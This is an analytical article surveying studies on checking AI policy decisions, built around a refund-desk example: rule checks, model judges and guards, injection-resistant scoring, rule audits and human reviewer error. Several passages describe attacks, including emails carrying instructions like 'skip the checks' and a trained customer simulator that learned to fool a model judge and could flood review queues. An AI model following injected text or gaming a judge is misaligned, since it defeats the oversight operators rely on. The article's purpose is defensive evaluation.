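Satellite makers shake their hardware before launch, reducing the vibration at frequencies where the structure would respond too strongly. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two language models read the written records of such tests for a solar array. Each model filled in a 76-field configuration, and a separate program used some of those fields to decide where to reduce the vibration. Nobody was trying to manipulate the records, so the study concerns ordinary errors.

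The checks reject a value outright if it lacks a unit, is physically implausible, conflicts with the measurement files or falls outside the conditions the later calculation was built for. A value that passes still needs support, which can come from a quotation that a program looks up in the records or from the second language model's agreement. The study compared three ways of combining them, using 23 correct configurations and 16 errors that the researchers inserted into fields the program uses.

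| Acceptance rule | Correct configurations stopped | Inserted errors let through |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: the quotation or the second model supports the value | 0 of 23 | 2 of 16 without the measurement-file check, 0 with it |
| Consensus: the second model agrees, or the measurement files help settle a disagreement | 0 of 23 | 0 of 16 |
| Strict: neither the quotation nor the second model raises an objection | 4 of 23 | 0 of 16 |

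The two errors that passed the lenient rule were omissions. One configuration left out one of the three directions of vibration, and the other listed only one of the two aborted runs mentioned in the records. Everything the configurations did include was in the records, so the quotations were accurate. The second model exposed the mistakes by listing the missing items. A refund desk has the same problem when a customer disputes two charges and the model reports only one, quoting the email accurately.

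The strict rule's false alarms came from the quotation check, which rejected correct values when the quotations didn't contain them. In a separate test by Wu and colleagues, the check removed 61 values across ten sets of outputs, and 53 of them were correct. The eight wrong ones included accelerations that a model had copied without converting the units. Comparing a value with its source can therefore stop an altered fact, but it also rejects many correct values when models quote carelessly. The team later had the program accept quotations with marked gaps and ask the model again about the values that still failed. The number of correct configurations that the strict rule stopped then fell from five of 20 to one.

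Two inserted errors show the limits of a plausibility rule. The records set the maximum response at 65 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The rule accepts any maximum between 1 and 20 times the highest input level, which was 8 g, so the accepted range is 8 g to 160 g. It rejects 650 g, the result of a slipped decimal point, but accepts 56 g, which would have increased unnecessary vibration reduction by 16%. Only a comparison with another source, such as the measurement files or the second model's reading, can show that 56 g is wrong.

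The consensus rule's perfect result comes from a small test. Only one of the study's own model outputs had a wrong value in a field that the program used, and that output confused two units so badly that five of the six checks rejected it. The researchers invented the other errors. The rule raised no false alarms on the 23 correct configurations, but that would be compatible with a true rate of about 12% even if the configurations were independent, and they all describe the same series of tests. The study still shows that a check needs information from outside the answer to stop honest errors with plausible values. An operator with a second reading or an independent record for each important field has a better case for loosening the review threshold than one whose rules only compare the answer with limits.

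### A controller that replaces the model's decision

The refund rules can hold an approval, but they never turn a refusal into a payment. Some systems let code replace the model's decision with a different one. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, tested such a controller on 600 policy questions with three possible answers: not allowed, conditional or needs review. The controller uses the context of the task and the policy statements that a search has found for the case. The study ran the same system with and without the controller.

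The controller raised accuracy from 53.8% to 61.2%, but it changed 401 of the 600 decisions. It corrected 181 wrong decisions and made 137 right ones wrong. In the other 83 cases, it replaced one wrong answer with another. The effect depended heavily on the type of task.

| Type of task (150 each) | Accuracy without the controller | Accuracy with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a policy | 40.7% | 32.0% |
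| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% |
| Detecting conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100% |

The right answer to all 150 conflict tasks was "needs review", so a program that always gave that answer would have matched the controller's perfect score. On the other 450 tasks, the controller lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%.

The damage came from treating the controller's decision as final. If the system had instead sent all 401 disagreements between the model and the controller to a person, reviewers would have seen 264 of the model's 277 wrong decisions, or about 95%. They would also have seen 137 of its 323 correct decisions, a false-alarm rate of about 42%, and would have had to review two thirds of all cases. That is too much work for most operators, but the review wouldn't have turned correct decisions into wrong ones unless the reviewers made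 mistakes.

The controller was also a poor example of a hard rule in that it applied general logic to whatever policy text the search returned, while the refund rules have a specific condition for each part of one policy. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend limiting such controllers to policies that code can represent precisely, such as an explicit prohibition or a requirement for a particular document. Their results fit that advice but can't confirm it, since one expert supplied all the correct answers and the team tested the system on the same 600 tasks it had used while developing it.

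### Wrong decisions that break no rule

*Think Before You Act* tests code checks and a model's judgment separately and together. Its gate combines code checks with a decision model's answers to questions, and gives an airline's customer-service agent up to two chances to revise a flagged action. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate on 50 tasks was 50.0% without a gate, 57.1% with only the decision model's questions, 68.0% with only the code checks and 72.0% with both. The code checks produced most of the improvement. The difference between 68.0% and 72.0% is two tasks in a single run, so it may be due to chance.

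An agent might also improve simply because it gets a second chance. To test this, the researchers flagged every booking change once, whether or not it was wrong. GPT-4.1's success rate stayed at 50.0%, which suggests that the content of the checks mattered. But in a separate set of runs with another agent, gpt-oss-120b, the full gate and random flags both raised the share of tasks completed in all three attempts from 32% to 42%.

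The team also built a check for when the agent gives up and hands the customer to a person. In trials on the airline tasks, this check flagged 26% of the handovers in conversations that had ended successfully. Because of these false alarms, the team switched it off for those tasks. The remaining gate limits the harm from false alarms by letting the agent's next proposal through unchecked after two revisions. This prevents a mistaken rule from blocking a customer indefinitely, but it also lets a bad booking through if the agent persists.

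The most important limit is that the questions derived from the policy can't expose every wrong action. In a sample of 260 labelled actions, 101 were wrong, and for 42 of those, even correct answers to the questions would have indicated no violation. The questions could therefore have exposed at most 59 of the 101 wrong actions, or 58%. They covered the policy rather than everything the customer had asked for, so an agent could, for example, change a booking in a way that the airline allows but the customer didn't want. An operator who loosens the review threshold after adding such a gate exposes customers to more of the errors that the gate can't catch.

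Adding more checks between fields can't close this gap if the fields themselves are false. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examines what a program can establish from the record of a decision, such as why a dataset item received its label or why a company cleared an image for publication. Brandes made 164 variants of three synthetic records, introducing one defect into each variant.

| Defect | Variants | Does a basic format check reject them? |
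|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | Yes, all |
| A field that should hold an answer is empty | 60 | No |
| A field required for this type of decision is missing | 23 | No |
| Two parts of the record contradict each other or don't fit together | 30 | No |

The format check even accepted a record with no claim, no rule, no scope, no limits and no way to challenge the decision. Brandes added checks that reject the other 113 variants. One group tests nine relations within the record. For instance, the evidence that a rule relies on must appear in the record's list of evidence, the person or body that issued the decision must be the one with the stated authority, and no evidence may be dated after the decision. Because he designed both the defects and the checks, the checks were guaranteed to detect these variants, and the result doesn't show how often they would find errors in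 real records.

The relations can also cause false alarms. One allows only 24 hours after the decision to create the record, since a later record may contain reasons people thought of afterwards. A clerk who truthfully completes a record two days late would break this rule. Brandes makes the interval adjustable, but a longer interval leaves more time to invent reasons.

None of the checks can detect a false record whose parts agree. A program that reads only the record must give the same result for two identical records, even if only one of them is true. The misread $4 subscription charge passes the refund rules for the same reason. Brandes concludes that establishing the truth requires something outside the record, such as an inspection of the evidence it cites or a second record by a party that the decision-maker doesn't control.

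## Experiments on models that read the policy

The misread $4 subscription charge satisfies every refund rule because the rules use only the fields. A model used as a checker can also read the customer's email, and it might notice that "took $4 again" describes a repeated charge and send the refund to a clerk. In experiments, some checkers make almost no mistakes, while others stop so many correct decisions that they would create more review than they save.

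### What a model checker can add

Suppose the refund policy also forbids misleading replies. A program can search for banned phrases, but a reply can mislead without using any of them, for instance by calling a fee "standard" when most customers don't pay it. A model can compare the reply with the account and judge the impression it gives. The model can also apply a general clause to a case nobody foresaw. The desk's policy sends other forms of compensation to manual review, so a model checker could stop an offer of a free month even though no rule mentions free months.

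Some models apply a written policy accurately. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios that each place one operation in two lawful contexts and two forbidden ones. For example, a refund may be lawful under an active delegation and forbidden after its withdrawal. A checker that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half the contexts wrong. Two of the eight configurations, which used Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another, Nemotron, let through 58 of the 80 forbidden operations.

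The main weakness is that the second model also reads the email, so text that misleads the first model into skipping the checks may mislead the second as well. The $5 rule doesn't have this problem because it takes the amount from billing and never uses the email. An operator could withhold the email from the second model, but then it couldn't detect the misread charge.

False alarms also limit a checker's usefulness. At the invented desk with 10,000 cases a month, loosening the review threshold avoided about 1,980 ordinary reviews and left about 8,700 correct ordinary decisions above the threshold. A checker that sent 23% of those decisions to clerks would add back about as many reviews as the looser threshold avoided.

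### One guard at two settings

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called a guard, which reads the policy, the user's request, the proposed action and the relevant records, then returns a level from 0 (pass) through 2 (verify) to 4 (block). Every violation in the test uses a permitted tool in a forbidden way, such as making a transfer above a limit, so the guard can't catch violations just by recognising forbidden tools.

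The main test has 535 episodes with a violation and 535 without. The table shows the guard's results before and after training, under two rules for when its answer stops an action.

| Guard and blocking rule | Violations missed | Compliant episodes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, blocks only at level 4 | 105 (19.63%) | 19 (3.55%) |
| Untrained, blocks from level 2 | 17 (3.18%) | 78 (14.58%) |
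| Trained, blocks only at level 4 | 44 (8.22%) | 40 (7.48%) |
| Trained, blocks from level 2 | 16 (2.99%) | 67 (12.52%) |

The first two rows use the same answers from the same model and differ only in the treatment of "verify". Blocking from level 2 catches 88 more violations and stops 59 more compliant episodes. The two rows are points on the same curve of missed violations against false alarms, and the operator chooses between them as they would choose a review threshold. A vendor that advertises a miss rate of 3.18% therefore does not necessarily have a better guard than one that reports 19.63%, since both figures can describe the same model.

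Training shifted this curve, rather than only moving the guard along it, at the point where the trained guard blocks only at level 4. Under that rule, training reduces misses but increases false alarms, which either change could explain, so the two guards need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate. An operator could match the trained guard's rate by applying the stricter rule to a random 36% of the untrained guard's episodes and the level-4 rule to the rest. Both guards would then block 7.48% of compliant episodes, but the untrained guard would miss about 13.8% of violations, compared with 8.22% for the trained guard.

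The shift is much smaller under the stricter rule, where training removes only one miss, though it also removes 11 false alarms. Much of what the guard learned was to answer "block" where it had answered "verify". It gave level 2 to 239 of the 3,521 proposed actions before training and to 101 afterwards.

At the trained guard's false-alarm rate of 7.48%, the refund desk would review about 650 correct decisions and keep roughly two thirds of the saving from a looser threshold. But the rate may not hold in a new setting. In a small test of 180 cases from a different simulated environment, training cut misses from 20.0% to 2.2% but raised false alarms from 34.4% to 47.8%. The desk's saving would disappear at about half that final false-alarm rate.

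The main test also provides little evidence about policies that are hard to code. Shang and colleagues intend the guard for policies that nobody has turned into code, but they tested it on coded policies and kept only cases on which a rule-checking program could give a definite verdict. They didn't compare the guard with a complete set of coded rules.

### A model judge and two human annotators

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, used a model to judge policies that seemed to need interpretation. They studied a simulated flight-booking assistant with 20 policies. Code judged 16 of them. For the other four, a model judge assessed whether the assistant had:

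- mentioned premium options when they were available
- suggested a return flight when one was plausible
- obtained explicit confirmation before changing a booking
- kept internal pricing codes private

Two of the researchers then independently labelled 208 examples of these four policies. They disagreed on only one, which suggests that the policies were clear enough for people to apply. The table compares the judge's verdicts with the researchers' labels on the other 207.

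| | People found a violation | People found no violation |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge reported a violation** | 38 | 121 |
| **The judge reported none** | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 77% of the examples, and the people flagged 20%. The judge caught 38 of the 42 violations (90%), but it also flagged 73% of the compliant examples. It did worst on the most serious of the four policies, which requires confirmation before a change. Every violation it reported under that policy was a false alarm.

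If a judge with these rates checked the decisions above the refund desk's loose threshold, it would send the clerks about 6,400 correct ordinary decisions, more than three times the number of reviews that threshold saves. It would also send them about 265 wrong decisions, so the clerks would find one mistake in every 25 cases.

When the judge was called repeatedly on 50 conversations, its labels agreed more than 90% of the time, so repetition wouldn't have revealed that it was often wrong. Only the comparison with human annotators showed this. Both annotators belonged to the research team, and an outside group might have labeled some conversations differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

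The same project shows how someone could exploit such a judge. The team trained a model to play customers who provoke violations and based part of the model's reward on the judge's verdicts. Under one training method, the judge's reports of unconfirmed booking changes rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a program that checked for actual unconfirmed changes found none. The simulated customer had apparently learned to produce conversations that the judge misread. A real attacker who could see which messages caused delays might use the same approach to flood a review queue.

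### Stating where a rule stops

A checker can improve without any training if the policy's author explains the rules better. When Beno added examples and counterexamples to one-sentence rules for coding agents, Jev 1.14 caught more hazards and interrupted fewer harmless actions, an improvement that changing the threshold alone could not have produced. At the refund desk, the 30.6% false-alarm rate under the short rules would add more reviews than the looser threshold saves, while the 4.8% rate under the fuller rules would add about a fifth as many as it saves.

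The short rules caused so many interruptions partly because Jev judged each action against 23 of them, and a single false alarm would interrupt the agent. Jev wrongly matched a rule only 2.5% of the time, but the chance of a false alarm grew with each rule checked. The test also contained harmless actions that resemble dangerous ones. For example, a short rule against permanently deleting data leaves the model to decide whether it covers a trial run that deletes nothing, a move to the trash, or a deletion command quoted in a note.

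The improvement extended beyond Jev. The catch rate rose by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points on all 23 models that Beno tested with both versions, and the rule-level false-positive rate fell on 21 of them. Beno then replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions. The ten strongest models' results hardly changed, so they weren't just matching names, but six weaker models lost between 2 and 10 points. Three strong models also kept their gains when the boundaries appeared as ordinary paragraphs instead of lists.

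On 16 scenarios written after the first experiments, the fuller rules raised Jev's catch rate from 84.6% to 95.6% and reduced its interruptions from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless actions. Cloudflare's Clef Flash also caught more hazards with the fuller rules, but it interrupted seven harmless actions instead of three, so each operator still has to test its own model.

Part of the measured gain may reflect how the study defined a correct answer. The labels follow the fuller boundaries, so a model given only the short rule could lose marks for a narrower but reasonable reading. Models also wrote and labelled the cases, and Beno's company makes the policy engine the study was meant to improve. Even so, the same problem occurs at the refund desk, where any checker has to guess if the policy's owner never explains whether an activation fee counts as a service fee.

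### Lawful requests refused

A second test by Jing and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on formal permission rules. It used 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that work out who may access what. The programs supplied the correct answers, with 767 requests permitted and 448 forbidden. When two checkers worked in sequence, both had to approve a request.

| Checker | Forbidden requests approved | Lawful requests approved |
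|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 of 448 | 656 of 767 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Safeguard, which had made no mistakes on the written scenarios, wrongly denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests. In one, an employee asked to see an expense claim she had submitted. The policy gave submitters the rights of editors, and editors the right to view, but Safeguard failed to combine the two rules. Its false-denial rate of 22.7% would eliminate almost all of the saving at the refund desk.

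Adding Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed one wrong approval and vetoed 171 lawful requests. If a person reviewed every veto, adding Safeguard would be worthwhile only if preventing that one wrong approval justified about 171 reviews. Adding Qwen3.5-27B after the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 wrong approvals and eight lawful ones.

A checker can also appear strict because its answers are unreadable. In one run on the written scenarios, Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed answer in a set structure, and the software blocked any operation whose answer it couldn't parse. It blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of them only because the answer was unreadable, and it let through just 10 of the 80 lawful ones. With constrained decoding, which forces the answer into the required format, the checker again blocked every forbidden operation but let 71 lawful ones through,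 so counting only the forbidden operations blocked would not distinguish the two versions.

Even a readable verdict may not match the explanation that comes with it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studied filters for harmful text that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The verdict was sometimes "safe" after the reasoning had identified a danger, or "unsafe" after it had found nothing wrong. Training on examples whose reasoning supported the verdict reduced both kinds of mismatch, and further training of the model's internal workings reduced them again. Business decisions may produce mismatches at a different rate, but an auditor of refund decisions shouldn't assume that a sensible explanation led to the verdict. As one remedy, the checker could return a finding on each condition, and ordinary code could derive the verdict from those findings.

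### Limiting the influence of the evidence

These checkers read the policy and the evidence together, so text in an email can affect how they interpret the policy. TrustJev, the model by Xu and colleagues, separates the two. It chooses an action rather than checking one, but a checker could use the same design with "complies" and "violates" as its options.

TrustJev first gives each option *k* a policy score *a*<sub>*k*</sub>, using only the policy and the list of options. From the same inputs it computes a budget β, which limits how much the evidence can change any score. It then reads the email and gives each option an evidence score *e*<sub>*k*</sub>. With ē for the average evidence score, the correction *r*<sub>*k*</sub> and the final score *z*<sub>*k*</sub> are:

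$$r_k = \beta \tanh(e_k - \bar e), \qquad z_k = a_k + r_k$$

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so no email can raise or lower an option's score by more than β. In general decision tasks, the option with the highest final score is chosen.

The limit works only if the email cannot affect the policy scores or the budget, so the model's input contains each option's text twice. At every layer of the network, one copy can draw only on the policy and its own text, and the policy scores and budget come from this copy. The other copy can also draw on the email. The application marks where each part of the input begins and neutralises any imitation of those markers in the email.

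Let *m* be the leading option's advantage in policy score over the runner-up. At worst, an email takes β from the leader and adds β to a rival, which reduces the advantage by 2β. The email therefore can't change the decision if:

$$m > 2\beta$$

Suppose the refund desk suspends automatic refunds for a day, so the policy sends every email to Manual Review. TrustJev gives Manual Review a policy score of 3.0 and Approve a score of 0.5, so *m* is 2.5. With a budget of 1, the worst possible email leaves Manual Review at 2.0 and Approve at 1.5, so Manual Review wins whatever the email contains. With a budget of 1.5, the worst possible email leaves Manual Review at 1.5 and Approve at 2.0, so the guarantee no longer holds and an email might change the decision to Approve.

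On a normal day, the guarantee doesn't apply to the refund decision. A $3 request and a $200 request need different answers under the same policy, so the email must be able to change the outcome. The policy scores should then be close together, which makes *m* too small to satisfy the condition. The model therefore has to learn in training to resist an instruction such as "skip the checks".

Xu and colleagues train the model on related versions of each case. The model learns to keep its probabilities the same when an inserted instruction leaves the facts unchanged, and to change its preference when an edit to the facts or the policy changes the right answer. Another part of the training increases the gap between the policy scores when the policy alone settles the answer and keeps them close when the answer depends on the evidence.

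They compared a small version, with 0.6 billion parameters, against 14 other methods on three sets of tasks. One concerns authentication, another involves conflicts between instructions of different authority, and the third tests authorization under rules that a program can execute. The main measure, called Balance, combines accuracy without attacks (*x*) and with them (*y*):

$$\text{Balance} = \frac{2xy}{x+y}$$

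A model can't get a high Balance score by resisting attacks while ignoring the facts. TrustJev had the highest average Balance on all three sets, but it led the best alternative by only 0.57 to 1.05 percentage points.

The difference was larger when an attacker had many attempts. In a separate authorization test with 32 attacks on each case, TrustJev answered all 32 correctly for 95.77% of cases. The best competitor, a version of Kev trained for the task, did so for 80.98%. If the attempts were independent, those results would correspond to failure rates of about 0.14% and 0.66% per attempt. That gap of about half a percentage point would barely change an accuracy score, but it matters when an attacker can keep sending emails. The attacks came from a fixed pool, so the test didn't measure how the model would handle an attacker who learns from each reply.

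Xu and colleagues also point out that a stable decision can still be wrong. The condition protects whichever option has the higher policy score, even if the model has misunderstood the policy. Suppose TrustJev misreads the notice about suspended refunds and gives Approve the 3.0 and Manual Review the 0.5. With a budget of 1, it would approve every request that day, including one for $200, regardless of what the email contained.

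The bound can't correct the misread $4 charge, because the policy leaves that decision to the evidence and the model gets the evidence wrong. The attack test also doesn't cover a customer who lies about the charge, since it counts only attacks that leave the relevant facts unchanged. An operator could reasonably use a design like TrustJev to resist instructions in emails, but its stability condition is no reason to review fewer ordinary cases.

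### Model checkers compared with hard rules

Model checkers can cover more of a policy than hard rules can, although some clauses that seem to need judgment can be coded. Mishra and colleagues replaced their model judge with code for all four policies. For the confirmation policy, the code searches for booking changes without an earlier explicit confirmation. They acknowledge that the code may miss violations that depend on meaning.

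Code does better than a model when the fields already contain the relevant facts. In the door-lock experiment by Zhan and colleagues, compiled code stopped every forbidden request, while the model checkers let some through. Shang and colleagues found a similar gap while preparing training data. Of the 1,095 actions that their rule-checking program classed as violations, Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 180 as compliant, even though it had a record of what each action had done. The team didn't settle all of these disagreements, so some may be errors in the code.

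Hard rules are also easier to test, because repeating a test can't change the result. Jing and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B three times on the same written scenarios, asking directly for a decision with some sampling randomness. Across the runs, it approved 57, 41 and 71 of the 80 lawful requests, and 3, 0 and 14 of the 80 forbidden ones. Less randomness would make the answers steadier, but hosted services can also change without notice. When Beno sent identical requests two weeks apart, the catch rates of two models changed by 2.5 to 3.8 points. An operator who relies on a hosted checker should therefore regularly rerun a fixed set of labelled cases, even if the policy hasn't changed.

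Running the model often costs little compared with reviewing false alarms. With the fuller rules, Jev took a median of 120 milliseconds per action and cost $0.46 per thousand actions, so 10,000 checks of that size would cost $4.60. Reviewing the trained guard's 650 false alarms at $2 each would cost about $1,300. Coded rules cost even less to run than the model, but someone has to write them and keep them up to date.

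Shared mistakes are harder to estimate. Yang's measurements showed that two model checkers can miss the same harmful actions far more often than independent failures would predict. One cause is missing text. In Beno's experiment on 20 long actions, ten models caught every hazard when they received the full text, but all ten fell to 65.2% when Beno cut off everything after the first 16 kilobytes. Switching between those models wouldn't have helped, since none of them had the missing text. Training can also pass on mistakes. In the study by Shang and colleagues, Claude models wrote the requests, proposed the actions and labelled the training data, so the guard may have learned their mistakes.

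The refund desk's checker has the same weakness if it receives only the email and the first model's answer, and it may well read "took $4 again" as another service fee. The customer's billing history would help more than a third reading of the email, because a $4 charge on the same day of every month looks like a subscription. A hard rule could also use that history to hold any supposed service fee that recurs monthly for the same amount.

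## Audits of rules and evidence from working systems

Operators need to know how many honest errors pass the check on their own cases, but very little published evidence covers this. The closest evidence comes from a trial on 11 loan applications, an audit of 188 court judgments and a social network's tests of its reviewers. None of the three measured honest errors before and after an operator added a check and loosened the review threshold.

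### Eleven loan applications at an Austrian bank

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype built during an internship at Erste Bank. The prototype checks for oversights, such as a missing form, in the documents that account managers prepare for loans to companies.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads each of the 90 numbered paragraphs in the bank's lending policy. It writes a rule only if the paragraph requires something of the application's content and a sample application contains the relevant kind of information. Paragraphs about who may approve a loan, for example, produce no rule. Voboril ran this step five times and got 34 to 36 rules per run. Of the 37 different rules produced, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. This consistency is reassuring, but the model could have misread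 a paragraph the same way each time. Because the rules are kept separate from the later checks, an expert can correct them first.

Voboril kept the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs. The model then compared each rule with each of 11 real applications, making 396 checks.

| Verdict | Checks |
|---|---|
| Compliant, or the rule doesn't apply | 290 (73.2%) |
| Policy exception, a departure that the account manager must document | 41 (10.4%) |
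| Non-compliant | 38 (9.6%) |
| Missing information | 25 (6.3%) |
| Manual review required | 2 (0.5%) |

The bank already knew of 13 policy exceptions in these applications, and the model marked 11 of them. It recognised a twelfth but answered "compliant" because the application already mentioned it. It missed the last, a new loan with no covenants (obligations such as keeping a financial ratio above some level), because the application listed covenants from an earlier loan and the model couldn't tell which loan they belonged to. A hard rule that only tested whether the application listed any covenants would have missed this exception too. With so few known exceptions, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%.

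Voboril reviewed selected findings with an expert, who confirmed several problems. One application lacked a required form on environmental and social risks, and another had large gaps in its financial analysis. The model also found exceptions that nobody had marked, such as missing collateral. It correctly reported that an industry risk analysis was missing, but the analysis was missing only because the researchers hadn't given the model all the documents.

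Some of the non-compliant and policy-exception verdicts were wrong, but Voboril doesn't say how many or describe the errors, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The number of violations among the 290 "compliant" verdicts is also unknown, because nobody checked them all. Most of the "missing information" verdicts came from references to documents the model couldn't open.

Voboril prefers false alarms to missed violations, because a person can dismiss a false alarm. The 106 flags amount to almost ten per application, although several may concern the same problem. That many may be tolerable for a large corporate loan that staff already review in full, but would be absurd for a $3 refund. Voboril concludes that the prototype can't replace a full manual review, so the trial gives no reason to review fewer applications.

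### Reference programs that break the policy

Rules can be wrong even when they are written in code. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test whether models can apply written policies. In some of these, a program calculates the answer that counts as correct.

On a form used in the RuleArena Tax benchmark, the taxpayer must subtract line 21 from line 18 and enter zero if the result is zero or less. The benchmark's code for computing reference answers left out the second step. In one case it calculated 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090 and carried the negative number forward, which produced a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703 under the form's rules. When Xiao and Cai restored the missing step, 27 of the 300 reference answers changed. A model that had followed the form in those cases would have lost marks. Another part of the benchmark's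 code did apply the zero, so comparing the two parts would have exposed the mistake.

A second error was harder to spot because two mistakes cancelled out. In a case from DeonticBench, a taxpayer, Alice, should receive a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father, Bob. The program counted Bob twice and omitted Alice, so it still calculated $4,000 in exemptions and the right tax. Anyone who tested only the final amount would have accepted this program. A test with a taxpayer who has no dependents would have been more useful, because the program has no separate allowance for the taxpayer.

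Checking code can also apply the wrong limit or misread a correct answer. A scheduling task in WorkArena++ allows at most one hour between requests, but its checker used a 24-hour limit and accepted a two-hour gap. LegalBench's scoring code deleted decimal points, so it read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million and rejected it. Fixing the scorer raised the acceptance rate by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models on 96 cases, with their answers unchanged.

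Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose materials they could inspect and examined some parts more thoroughly than others, so their findings can't be used to estimate how often a company's rules contain such errors. The findings do show that code can run without raising an error, and even give correct totals, while breaking the policy it is supposed to implement.

The 27 combinations in the refund example test whether the code does what its author intended. To test whether the code follows the policy, someone should work out the expected answers from the policy text without looking at the code. The cases should include values just inside and outside each limit, and the tests should compare intermediate results, such as the count of earlier refunds, as well as the final decision.

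Reading a policy's code is an unreliable way to audit it. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes which requests a cloud access policy allows. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest sub-task.

### Amazon's policy checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a policy check called Automated Reasoning checks for text written by language models. A language model translates the customer's policy and each answer into formal logic. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, then tests the answer against the policy. According to AWS's *Prove It, Part 2*, every verdict the solver reaches comes with a proof that the customer can inspect.

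AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". It gives no error rate from customers' live systems and doesn't specify what happens to an answer that fails. AWS's later post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the 99% figure to unambiguous translations into logic. Customers' emails are often ambiguous, so the figure may not apply to them.

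*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper on the method by An, Bayless and colleagues, reports soundness above 99% on its benchmarks, meaning that the system very rarely declared an invalid statement valid. The soundness figure does not count false alarms. Of the paper's 30 authors, 29 list AWS as an employer.

The proof is reliable only if the rule was translated correctly. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which reversing a "greater than" sign changes the rule but not the solver's verdict, because neither version contains a contradiction. If this happened to the $5 rule, the desk would hold small refunds and pass large ones. AWS's refinement tool proposes corrections when a customer's tests fail, and the customer approves each change, but someone still has to write tests that would expose the reversed sign.

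*Prove It, Part 3* (Chunawala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) says that a team can go from a compliance document to checks in production in 30 minutes. That may be long enough to generate the rules, but it leaves little time for someone who knows the policy to test them. AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) warns that automated reasoning checks aren't suitable for subjective decisions that need human judgment. They also wouldn't catch the misread $4 charge, because the solver, like the refund rules, would accept the model's claim that the charge was a service fee.

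Evidence about other software is more about attacks than ordinary errors. *Nudge the Judge* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 open-source applications built on Jev and found that outside text could often change their decisions.

### How much reviewers miss

A strict threshold prevents errors only if reviewers notice them. Pinterest has compared reviewers and models with policy experts who labelled the same content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report the results for two policies, A and B, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They keep the actual rates confidential and give only each rate's difference, in percentage points, from that of one trained reviewer who isn't a policy expert.

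| Labels from | Violations found (A) | Harmless items flagged (A) | Violations found (B) | Harmless items flagged (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Majority of three model answers | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |

Three reviewers did better than one on every measure. Three model answers performed close to a single reviewer under policy B but missed more violations under policy A. Models varied a great deal, so replacing a clerk with one could help or hurt, depending on the model.

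These differences also show the minimum share of violations that a single reviewer missed. Nobody can find more than 100% of the violations, so Gemini's gain of 8.2 points means that a single reviewer missed at least 8.2% of them under policy B. An earlier paper, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026), found that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 22.6 points more of the adult-content violations than a single reviewer, who must therefore have missed at least 22.6%. The model also flagged harmless items 57.2 points more often. The test set contained extra rare and difficult items, so reviewers may do better on ordinary content.

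Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of violations independently, a majority of three misses:

$$3m^2 - 2m^3$$

With *m* at 22.6%, the majority would miss 13.0% if reviewers made mistakes independently, an improvement of 9.6 points. The actual improvement on adult content was 4.0 points. Independent mistakes would produce that result only if a single reviewer missed about 42% of violations. More likely, reviewers tend to miss the same difficult items. A refund desk that assigned three clerks to each case would triple its review costs and might still miss many of the same errors.

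Heavy workloads are a separate concern. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which a company can win a judgment because the defendant never responds. Court staff review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year. The researchers estimate that staff spend about four minutes on each request and check more than a dozen legal requirements.

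Law students reviewed 188 granted judgments for the study, with at least three people labelling each case. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% awarded amounts that the court should have reduced, and 32% had errors requiring an amended filing. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had major defects, and the court rejected none of those six. Six cases are too few to estimate precisely how often the court catches such defects, since a court that caught 39% of them would still miss all six about one time in 20.

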